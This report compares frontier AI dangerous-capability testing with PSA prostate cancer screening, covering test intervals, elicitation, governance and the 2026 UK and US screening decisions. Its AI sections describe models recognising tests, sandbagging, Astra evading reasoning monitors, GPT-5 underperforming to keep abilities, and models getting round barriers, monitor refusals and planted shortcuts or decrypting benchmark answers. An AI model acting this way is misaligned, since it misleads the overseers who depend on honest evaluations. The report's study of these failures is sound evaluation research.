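buffer = speed of progress × (time between tests + preparation time).

Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points a month, the developer tests it every three months, and the developer needs four months to put safeguards in place. The buffer should be 2 × (3 + 4) = 14 points. In the worst case, the model passes the alarm level just after a test. By the next test it has used up 6 points of the buffer, and the remaining 8 give the developer the four months it needs. If the score rises twice as fast, the model uses up 12 points before the next test, and the remaining 2 give the developer only half a month.

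Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set a target of evaluating the company's models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause its release or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

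Spacing tests by growth in effective compute limits how much a model can change between them, but the tests come sooner when compute grows faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. If it grows a hundredfold, the same increase takes less than five. The people building safeguards may not work any faster. Shah and colleagues accept that accelerating progress could leave very little time to react, and suggest that AI may have to take over more of the safety work.

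The April 2026 version of the framework ties the main assessments to events. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions again if they have gained enough ability to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It may test more often or move its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. Moving the threshold makes sense if it was set too low, but a developer in a hurry could also do so to avoid dealing with an inconvenient alert.

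*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a score of 10% for its policy on how often to test, because the company did not explain what its safety buffer was or how it chose the frequency. The 2026 version of the company's framework describes the buffer in almost the same words. Without a figure for the buffer's size, outsiders cannot calculate whether AI progress in 2026 has used it up.

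Other companies' publications suggest that buffers are thin. Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded the notable scores on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, so those tests can no longer give advance warning about models that capable. When OpenAI announced its concern about Astra, the model might already have been at the Critical level. OpenAI gained time by delaying the release, which may be the only way to gain time once a buffer is gone.

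### Gains that fall between tests

Length bias applies to AI capabilities as well. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs four months to prepare safeguards. If a skill takes a year to grow from the alert score to the dangerous level, a test will always catch it in time. If it takes five months, only a test in the first month leaves enough time, and the chance of that is one in three. If it takes three months, a test will still catch it on the way up, but always too late. In general, the chance of a warning that comes early enough is

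(growth time − preparation time) ÷ time between tests,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Testing more often helps with the five-month skill but not with the three-month one, which requires a lower alarm or safeguards prepared in advance.

Shah and colleagues assume that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that general ability does not leap ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Even if that is true, a particular dangerous skill could still improve suddenly. Bova and colleagues point out that danger might stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has produced sudden jumps in narrow areas. Better tools can also make a model more capable after its release, between one test and the next.

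A fast-growing capability differs somewhat from a fast-growing tumour that escapes screening, because the next test may well find the capability, though by then the model is already dangerous. A developer that has not yet released the model can still hold it back, so a test just before release is valuable even when it gives no advance warning.

Length bias also makes a developer's record of warnings look better than it should. The capabilities it flagged well in advance will mostly be those that grew slowly, so a long list of successful warnings is weak evidence that the developer would catch a capability that emerged suddenly.

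### What would show that warnings work?

Nobody can run a trial like ERSPC on AI models, but cancer researchers have a less demanding measure. The National Cancer Institute considers a fall in late-stage cancers better evidence than a rise in five-year survival that screening is reducing deaths. The AI equivalent would be a fall in the number of dangerous capabilities that developers discover only after releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

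To measure whether earlier detection gives developers more time to act, researchers would need a public record of every alarm, including false ones, and of the dangerous capabilities that no alarm caught. For each alarm, the record would give its date, the developer's forecast of when the model would become dangerous, the dates when work on safeguards began and ended, and the model's release date. Without the false alarms and missed capabilities, a developer could make its warnings look earlier just by lowering the score that triggers an alarm.

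OpenAI has published some of these dates for Astra. The warning clearly changed what the company did. A similar concern led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. Neither case shows that the warning prevented any harm.

The absence of an attack would not show that earlier detection had helped. Prospect's *The dark side of early diagnosis* (2018) describes 200 women who have breast screening, 12 of whom are treated for cancer and survive. Screening saved one of them. The other 11 would have survived without it, but they may also believe that it saved them. A developer whose model causes no disaster could likewise be wrong to credit its safeguards. A documented attack that failed because of a safeguard added after an early warning would be much better evidence.

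## How does a model differ from a patient?

A tumour stays the same size however well a doctor looks for it, but a model's abilities are harder to separate from the way people test them. This is one of several differences that weaken the comparison with PSA screening. Other differences favour AI testing, because testers can do things to software that no doctor could do to a patient.

### Scores depend on the tester's effort

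The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how much test results depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. AISI's paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it tools like a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which such techniques matched the gain from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

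Supporting software can also make a large difference to a model's performance. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best such software in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. The advantage later shrank, but AISI could not tell whether the software had become less important or the tasks had become too easy.

Testers usually limit a model's computing time by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much higher token limits than usual on five benchmarks.

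| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

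The mathematics figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The command-line and programming scores rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. On the medical questions, however, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

The researchers also let the models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Computing time therefore seems to help most where a model can check its work. A hacking program can detect immediately whether a break-in has succeeded, but someone growing cells may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

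The effect is large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the most advanced models tested, that length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model could finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on another set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the tests did not reach any model's limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found no plateau when seven models attempted simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system.

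Attackers could easily afford a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt with that limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testing is expensive mainly because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

A low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. This seriously weakens evaluations as a way to rule out dangerous capabilities, but not as a way to detect them.

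Skill matters in medicine too, as the gap between expert and local radiologists in PROBASE showed. But a radiologist's skill does not change the tumour, whereas giving a model extra tools and computing time partly creates the ability that testers measure. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how much help the model gets. A sensible choice is the help that a plausible attacker could provide. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, takes this approach, but the reviewers wanted more detail about the resources it assumes attackers have.

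AISI recommends plotting a model's score against its computing time to check whether the curve has flattened. This helps somewhat, but a flat curve can be misleading. In the simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools might still produce larger gains.

### A negative result expires

A model can become more dangerous after testing even if nobody alters its weights, because someone may write better supporting software for it. When AISI compared systems on programming, it found that the newest models with basic software had never caught up with the best systems built on the previous generation. A model that passed its tests with basic software may therefore later outperform a newer model that failed.

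Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, as OpenAI did when it made gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology. Computing also gets cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, lower than for the previous versions. If prices halve every year, an attack that needs $8,000 of computing time now would cost $1,000 in three years, and more people could afford it.

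A normal PSA result also goes out of date, so screening programmes repeat the test every few years. AISI has suggested testing AI models at intervals throughout their lives. The right interval is harder to choose for models, because a new tool could make many previously cleared models more capable in the same week, whereas one man's cancer grows without affecting other men. Developers need to retest when such a tool appears, even if the next routine test is months away. A late positive result is less useful for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

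### When a model recognises the test

A prostate makes the same amount of PSA whether or not anyone plans to measure it, but a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked them which were which. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. These results show that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they consider the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour when they suspect a test.

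Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's results from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts, internal signs suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

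Models can behave worse in tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

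peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an effect in the more familiar direction. On a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task belonged to a benchmark of behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative. They may be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added instruction revealed what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark.

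These experiments concern how a model chooses to behave. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence that they tried it spontaneously. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did badly in tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was, so this is not clear evidence of spontaneous sandbagging.

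Detecting sandbagging may be getting harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag undetected by programs that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had set out to make the model evade the monitors, and did not find that it sandbagged in ordinary use. But Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there.

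Recognizing a test can also make a model's score too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score that counted those answers as correct would overstate how well the model searches.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, could make the PSA template less useful than any other difference would. A test's sensitivity, when measured on models that try their best, is a poor guide to how well it detects dangerous capabilities in a model that does not. A second test may not help if the model recognises that one too. The PSA test also misses some prostate cancers, but not because the cancers are trying to avoid detection. So far, the evidence of sandbagging comes mostly from experiments in which people gave the model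 an instruction or a goal. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that sandbags successfully looks the same as one that lacks the ability.

### Training to the test

A developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test. Refusal training, for example, may lower a model's score on questions about weapons without removing the underlying knowledge. Anthropic therefore tests versions of its models without safeguards.

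A man can do something slightly similar by taking certain drugs for an enlarged prostate. These lower his PSA, but the lower reading doesn't show that he is free of cancer. His doctor can ask about the drugs and allow for them, however. The man also has a strong reason to answer honestly, because he will suffer if the doctor misses a cancer, whereas a developer may profit from a reassuring result.

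Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. One defence is to build tests after training has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such tests of whether models respect restrictions. In one, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a barrier 64% of the time, and Astra 19%. In the other, a monitoring program had refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal 5% of the time, and Astra never did. Because OpenAI could not have trained Astra on either test, the improvement is more convincing than a better score on a test that existed before training ended.

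OpenAI built another test after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. It gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55% of attempts, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating during Astra's training, but says it did not create training tasks to match this test. It also warns that a model that never fails this test could still break rules in other settings.

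A developer can bias a result without training on the test. Suppose it trains ten equally dangerous versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the developer releases the version with the lowest score, that score will on average be about 8 points too low. A man could similarly have ten PSA tests and tell his doctor only the lowest result.

If a model is trained to the test, evaluators can't assume that the test's error rates stay the same from one use to the next. This problem can mostly be fixed if outsiders keep some tests secret, replace them often and see the results for every version of the model. Without such precautions, a good score may reflect how the model was trained more than how dangerous it is.

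### Each generation is new

Past patients are a better guide to new patients than past AI models are to new models. Doctors know how prostate cancer usually develops because they have followed earlier patients for decades. A man tested today has much the same kind of prostate as the men who joined ERSPC in 1993, so their results help to predict his.

For instance, AISI has repeatedly revised its estimate of how fast models are improving at hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months. A later estimate, which used a stricter success rate, was 4.7 months. AISI then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set, which take a person up to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer use the set to measure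 the limits of their abilities. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The trend also depends on elicitation. For models released over about a year, AISI found that progress looked about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same difference applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about three months. Developers that measure progress with small token budgets may therefore have too little time to prepare safeguards.

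AISI reports that new models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. This is a problem for developers that clear a model by comparing it with an earlier one, because a model with a lower average score could still be better at the one task an attacker needs.

This difference causes the most trouble for lead times and testing intervals, because both depend on knowing how fast a danger usually grows. Some patterns do carry over from one generation of models to the next. In AISI's hacking tests and METR's programming tests, the computing time a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Testers can use this pattern to judge whether a computing budget is large enough for a task, but not to predict what the next model will be able to do.

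### Someone else bears the harm

A man who declines a PSA test mostly puts himself at risk, so he can reasonably decide for himself. But the people a dangerous model might harm usually have no say in its release.

This affects the cutoff at which safeguards become worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an average of $2 billion in harm if the model were dangerous. Counting everyone's losses, the developer should add them if the probability of danger is above about 1%. But if the developer would bear only 1% of the harm, safeguards would save it at most $20 million, which is what they cost. It would have nothing to gain from adding them even if it were certain the model was dangerous. A developer could therefore be honest about the test results and still leave off safeguards that other people need.

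A patient's informed choice is therefore no guide to releasing models. The arithmetic of false positives and false negatives stays the same, since it does not depend on who suffers from the errors. On consent, tests for infectious diseases such as tuberculosis are a better comparison than PSA, because an untreated patient can infect other people.

### What testers can do with software

Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time, and a failed attempt does not tire or injure the model, whereas a biopsy injures a man. This makes it easier to find abilities that a model shows only rarely. If a model succeeds at a task once in every 100 attempts, five attempts have only a 5% chance of producing a success, but 300 attempts have a 95% chance. At $10 each, 300 attempts would cost $3,000.

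Repeating a test on a model, like repeating a PSA test, reduces the effect of chance but does not correct an error that affects every run, such as a bad prompt or a missing tool.

Test results from one copy of a model also apply to the other copies. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to be about as well behaved as Mythos 5 because the two were the same underlying model. A doctor can't apply one man's test results to another man, even his brother.

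Testers can also give two identical copies of a model the same task and change only one thing, such as the purpose of the test stated in the instructions. This kind of experiment, which is impossible in medicine, can show what caused a change in the model's behaviour. It cannot show whether a safeguard prevented an attack, because testers cannot copy the rest of the world.

Testers can also train a copy of a model to find the upper limit of its abilities, whereas a doctor cannot copy a patient to see how far his tumour might spread. The company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes training the model to improve at the ability being tested. This training might also counteract sandbagging, since it rewards the model for succeeding.

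The method works best where testers can recognise a good answer. This is easy for a hacking task but much harder for a new biological weapon, where testers have to rely on proxies. The method can also overstate the danger of a closed model, because an attacker without access to the weights may not be able to train it in the same way. In that case, the result is a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model than to what an ordinary user could do with it.

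Another advantage is that researchers can look inside a model. Li and colleagues describe studies that found signs of test awareness in models' internal activity. In some of these studies, researchers strengthened or weakened those signals and the models' behaviour changed, which is better evidence of an effect than a correlation. Reading what a model writes is less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

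Internal examination is valuable because, like an MRI after a PSA test, it measures something different from the first test. When a model gives misleading answers, there might still be internal signs of the right ones. But nobody yet knows how often such methods miss a hidden ability.

Finally, a developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge, either by leaving it out of the training data or training the model to forget it. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests leaving out information about particular tests, training tasks and methods of oversight, which could make it harder for models to work out what a test is for. Cam believes filtering is technically feasible, but admits that the case for it rests heavily on intuition and needs more experiments.

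Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology would be more like treating the disease than improving the test. Unlike a surgeon, a developer can keep the original model and go back to it if the removal does too much damage. But the same knowledge may be useful to medical researchers, and a user could sometimes supply the missing knowledge. A low score after removal could also mean that the model still has the knowledge and the testers failed to bring it out. GPT-5's behaviour in Apollo Research's tests suggests that a model with a long-term goal can have a reason to hide an ability it might otherwise lose.

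### PSA is not fixed either

This comparison may make PSA look more stable than it is. A man's PSA level also varies with age, infection and drugs, and a cancer can grow after a normal result.

The objection is right that medical test results also vary randomly and go out of date. Doctors can cope with this because they know the usual causes of variation and roughly how fast a patient's condition changes. They wait for an infection to clear before testing, ask about drugs that affect PSA, and can leave years between tests because most prostate cancers grow slowly. AI testers could get closer to this level of knowledge by retesting models more often and publishing how much scores change, although their figures would go out of date faster.

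Testing a man's PSA level does not change it. An infection raises the level whether or not he is tested, and earlier patients' results have no effect on it. A model, however, may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, and its developer may have trained it with that test in mind. Data on older models cannot fully solve this problem, because a newer model may react to a test that did not affect its predecessor, as Fable 5.2 seems to have done.

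A man has a PSA level before the doctor takes blood, but a model has no single score until testers decide which tools and how much computing time to allow. Error rates for an AI test therefore apply to a particular kind of model, tested in a particular way at a particular time. For a negative result to be convincing, testers also need some evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

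## Who decides whether to screen, and by what rules?

Two expert bodies considered mostly the same trials in 2026 and gave most men opposite advice. In May, the UK National Screening Committee published its recommendation against screening the general population. It supported a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. In November, the American Cancer Society, a charity that publishes screening guidelines for doctors, recommended a test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk.

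### The British decision

Men with a harmful variant of BRCA2, a gene that normally helps cells repair damaged DNA, are more likely to develop a fast-growing prostate cancer. Ministers make the final decision on screening, and the British government soon accepted the UK NSC's advice for England and expects to start screening these men in 2027, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026).

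Thirteen members attended the meeting in March that settled the recommendation. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) list an ethicist, a health economist, a geneticist and a patient representative among them, but no urologist. The committee had published a draft and invited comments for 12 weeks. It received 974 comments, and 834 respondents disagreed with the draft, many because they wanted screening for all men.

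The committee instead narrowed its draft offer by dropping men with variants of a related gene, BRCA1. Geneticists had advised that these men's risk was not high enough for the benefits of screening to outweigh the harms, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026).

### The American decision

The American guideline replaced advice from 2010 that most men should discuss the test with a doctor and decide for themselves. The American Cancer Society (2026) also recommends annual tests from age 45 for Black men and for men with a strong family history, such as a father or brother diagnosed before 65. It sets the PSA cut-off at 3.0 nanograms per millilitre up to age 69. From 70 to 74, the cut-off is 6.5 and men should decide individually whether to continue screening. *The American Cancer Society Just Issued New Guidelines For Prostate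 Cancer Screening* (Nield, 2026) reports that the society advises against screening from age 75.

The UK National Screening Committee counts Lithuania as the only country with a national PSA screening programme, though Croatia plans to start one in 2027. Since 2018, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on prevention, has left the decision to individual men aged 55 to 69. It is now reviewing that advice.

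### Why they disagreed

The British committee's model sends men with a raised PSA for an MRI before any biopsy, and allows for active surveillance afterwards. Many people who wrote to the committee thought it had modelled the old pathway, in which a raised PSA leads straight to a biopsy. After the consultation, the modellers also assumed that MRI scans would be cheaper and give fewer false alarms, and that more men would be willing to have one. The result for the general population was still negative. The American Cancer Society relies on second-stage tests and surveillance too, so modern methods do not explain why it and the committee disagree.

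The two bodies differ over how much harm remains once doctors use those methods. The British model predicts that half of the cancers screening finds at age 60 are overdiagnosed, and the committee says that most overdiagnosed cancers are treated. The American Cancer Society expects surveillance to spare many of these men treatment. Recent British figures support the American view, since only 7% of men with low-risk cancer had surgery or radiotherapy. But many men start on surveillance and have treatment later, as 61% of the monitored men in the ProtecT trial did. Cancer Research UK, which supports the committee, accepts that treating a man because his cancer has progressed is not automatically overtreatment.

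The size of the British estimate is also in doubt. Adam Brentnall, the statistician who estimated overdiagnosis from the CAP trial, told the Science Media Centre that the draft model did not match the rates at which British men of different ages develop prostate cancer and die of it, though he had not seen the final version. The committee has replied to critics of its overdiagnosis figures that they are the model's predictions, not assumptions fed into it. That is true, but the predictions could still be wrong if the model's cancer rates are wrong.

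Cost counted against screening in Britain, where the committee applied a limit of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit equal to one year in full health. In an invented example, a programme costs £30 million and gains 1,000 QALYs after subtracting all its harms. It does more good than harm, but at £30,000 per QALY it exceeds the limit. The minutes blur this distinction by stating that, using the cost limit, screening did not do more good than harm.

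The limit matters because some strategies came close to it. Prostate Cancer Research's *UKNSC review on prostate cancer screening* (2026) argues that modest changes to the model bring some of these strategies under £20,000. In *Decision to deny prostate cancer screening based on flawed economic model*, the charity adds that treating a man whose cancer is diagnosed at stage 4 may cost about £127,000 over his lifetime, more than the figure used in the model. The consultancy Deloitte produced that estimate, and the charity campaigns for screening, so the estimate needs an independent check. The American Cancer Society's announcement mentions no cost limit. The society does not pay for the tests it recommends, whereas the British committee advises governments that do.

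The British model also left out Stockholm3, the blood panel that outperformed PSA in a Swedish study. Members of the public and experts can propose topics to the committee, and in 2022 it received a request to include the panel. The company that owns the test would not let the committee publish the results of the analysis, so the committee did not use the data. Leaving the panel out may have made screening look worse than it could be. But it cannot explain the disagreement with the Americans, because their recommendation does not depend on Stockholm3 either. The modellers are now considering published evidence on the panel, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026).

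The two bodies differ most clearly in what they do when evidence is missing. Black men in America are nearly twice as likely as white men to die of prostate cancer, and the American Cancer Society took this as a reason to screen them earlier and more often. The British committee accepts that screening would find more cancers among Black men, but it recommended against screening them for now because there is very little research on whether it would do them more good than harm. Both positions are defensible. The Americans are more worried about deaths that waiting could cause, and the British about injuring healthy men with an unproven programme.

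Most guidelines do not reveal such choices. Sensible Medicine's *A plea for better cancer screening* cites a study in which more than two thirds of American guidelines recommending cancer screening either did not quantify benefits and harms or reported them in a way that made them hard to compare. Guidelines also rarely state how much benefit would justify the harm, which may be why experts with the same evidence disagree. The British cost limit is controversial, but it is public, so critics can argue about it.

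### The argument in The Cancer Letter

*The Cancer Letter*, an American newsletter on cancer research and policy, published both sides of the dispute over the new guideline. The day after the guideline's release, Otis Brawley, a former chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, and Ian Schonman warned in *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026) that many people would hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations. A week later, Ruth Etzioni, Richard Hoffman and Andrew Wolf, who helped write the guideline, replied in *Co-authors explain why ACS strengthened prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026) that new evidence and technology had made it possible to keep the benefit of screening while reducing the harm.

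Brawley and Etzioni then debated each other on the newsletter's podcast (*Otis Brawley and Ruth Etzioni debate new ACS prostate cancer screening guidelines*, 2026). Brawley accepts that a reasonable person could now recommend the PSA test to most men, provided each man decides with his own doctor. But he fears mass screening, in which organisations test large numbers of men without that conversation or proper follow-up. He said some had already taken the guideline as permission to do this, and that studies show mass screening does not save lives.

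Etzioni shares the concern but blames the "ecosystem" around the guideline rather than the guideline itself, including campaigners who oversell screening and journalists who oversimplify it. She also says people long believed screening did not work because researchers looked at short-term data and measured the effect wrongly.

Etzioni is right about the data, since the benefit in ERSPC grew for more than 20 years. Brawley's claim about mass screening is harder to support. PLCO found no clear difference between organised and haphazard testing, which could mean that both worked or that neither did. But he has good reason to worry about practice, because a guideline can help men only if doctors follow it, and many American men with the lowest-grade cancer still get treatment. If doctors also skip the MRI, American men could suffer much of the harm that, according to the guideline, modern methods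 should prevent.

### Ten criteria from 1968

Most screening committees still use rules that James Wilson, a British medical officer, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, wrote for the World Health Organization. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968) sets out ten criteria:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
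4. The disease has a recognisable early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors adequately understand the disease's natural history, meaning how it develops if nobody treats it.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost is reasonable in relation to spending on medical care as a whole.
10. Screening continues over time and is not a single campaign.

The British committee's present criteria cover the condition, the test, the treatment, the programme as a whole and its practical arrangements. They are stricter than the 1968 list in several ways. The committee wants an agreed cut-off based on how test results vary in the population. It also looks for evidence from randomised trials that screening reduces deaths or illness, and it requires the benefits to outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis and false positives. Another criterion is that planners should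 expect public pressure to widen a programme, of the kind seen in the prostate consultation, and be ready to justify their decisions scientifically.

PSA screening has not met this standard in Britain. A 2020 review found that the test failed several of the criteria, mainly because of false positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

### How AI testing measures up

The next table applies six of the main criteria to dangerous-capability evaluations. These criteria were not written for AI models, and the verdicts are this report's own.

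| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An understood natural history | Unmet | Testers cannot reliably predict how fast the next model will gain a skill, or how often a dangerous skill leads to an attack. |
| A validated test | Unmet | Testers can sometimes confirm a positive result, especially in hacking, but nobody has measured the error rates of a whole battery. |
| An agreed cut-off | Partly met | The main developers publish thresholds, but they differ between companies, and test scores often do not settle whether a model has crossed one. |
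| An effective response | Partly met | Safeguards block many harmful requests, but nobody knows how many attacks they prevent, and developers cannot recall published weights. |
| An agreed policy on whom to treat | Partly met | Each main developer says what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, but it judges its own models. |
| Benefit exceeding harm | Unmet | No study has compared the harm that testing and safeguards prevent with the harm they do. |

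A committee that applied these rules strictly would reject AI testing. But the rules assume that doing nothing is the safe choice, because screening can injure healthy people. Most AI tests injure nobody, and without them developers would know less about the dangers of the models they release. So the unmet criteria are a better reason to improve the tests than to abandon them. They are a stronger argument against responses with large downsides, such as holding back a useful model for a year.

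Policy may be the easiest part to improve. Developers could agree on a common response to a given level of ability without first working out how to measure error rates. They currently write their own policies, whereas a British man's treatment depends on a policy written by others, even though doctors still disagree about the value of PSA.

### Who decides about AI models?

AI developers mostly choose their own tests, set their own thresholds and judge the results themselves. Four laws now limit this freedom, mainly by requiring developers to explain what they do.

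| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No compulsory audit |
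| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other state laws | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice under the EU AI Act agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

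New York's penalties are smaller. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and says the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

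These laws do not specify the test scores at which a model is too dangerous to release. California's law, for instance, requires a developer to describe its own thresholds and then holds it to that description. A vague framework may therefore be easier to comply with than a precise one. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but may have no basis for objecting that a test was too easy.

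Outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR already run some of the tests. They have skills that some developers lack, and they can publish findings a company might prefer to play down. But they generally depend on developers for early access, and they can't stop a release. MCNAIR, for example, could criticise but not overturn Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below its higher biology threshold.

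The British screening committee neither sells the test nor treats the patients, and it publishes its evidence and answers its critics before ministers decide. No AI body has quite the same role. An AI equivalent would need secure funding, access to unreleased models, and enough staff to keep up with several releases a month. Such a body can stall. In November 2026, *The Cancer Letter* reported that the US task force on prevention had just held its first meeting in over a year.

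### Who gains from the result?

Medicine has conflicts of interest too. Urologists may gain from more screening because they earn money from biopsies and operations. Two doctors, Jatoi and Sah, accused the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, of writing PSA guidelines that benefit care providers financially. The network's panel replied in *Re clinical practice guidelines* that Jatoi and Sah had offered no specific evidence. The owner of the Stockholm3 test also had a commercial interest, and its refusal to allow publication kept the test out of the British analysis.

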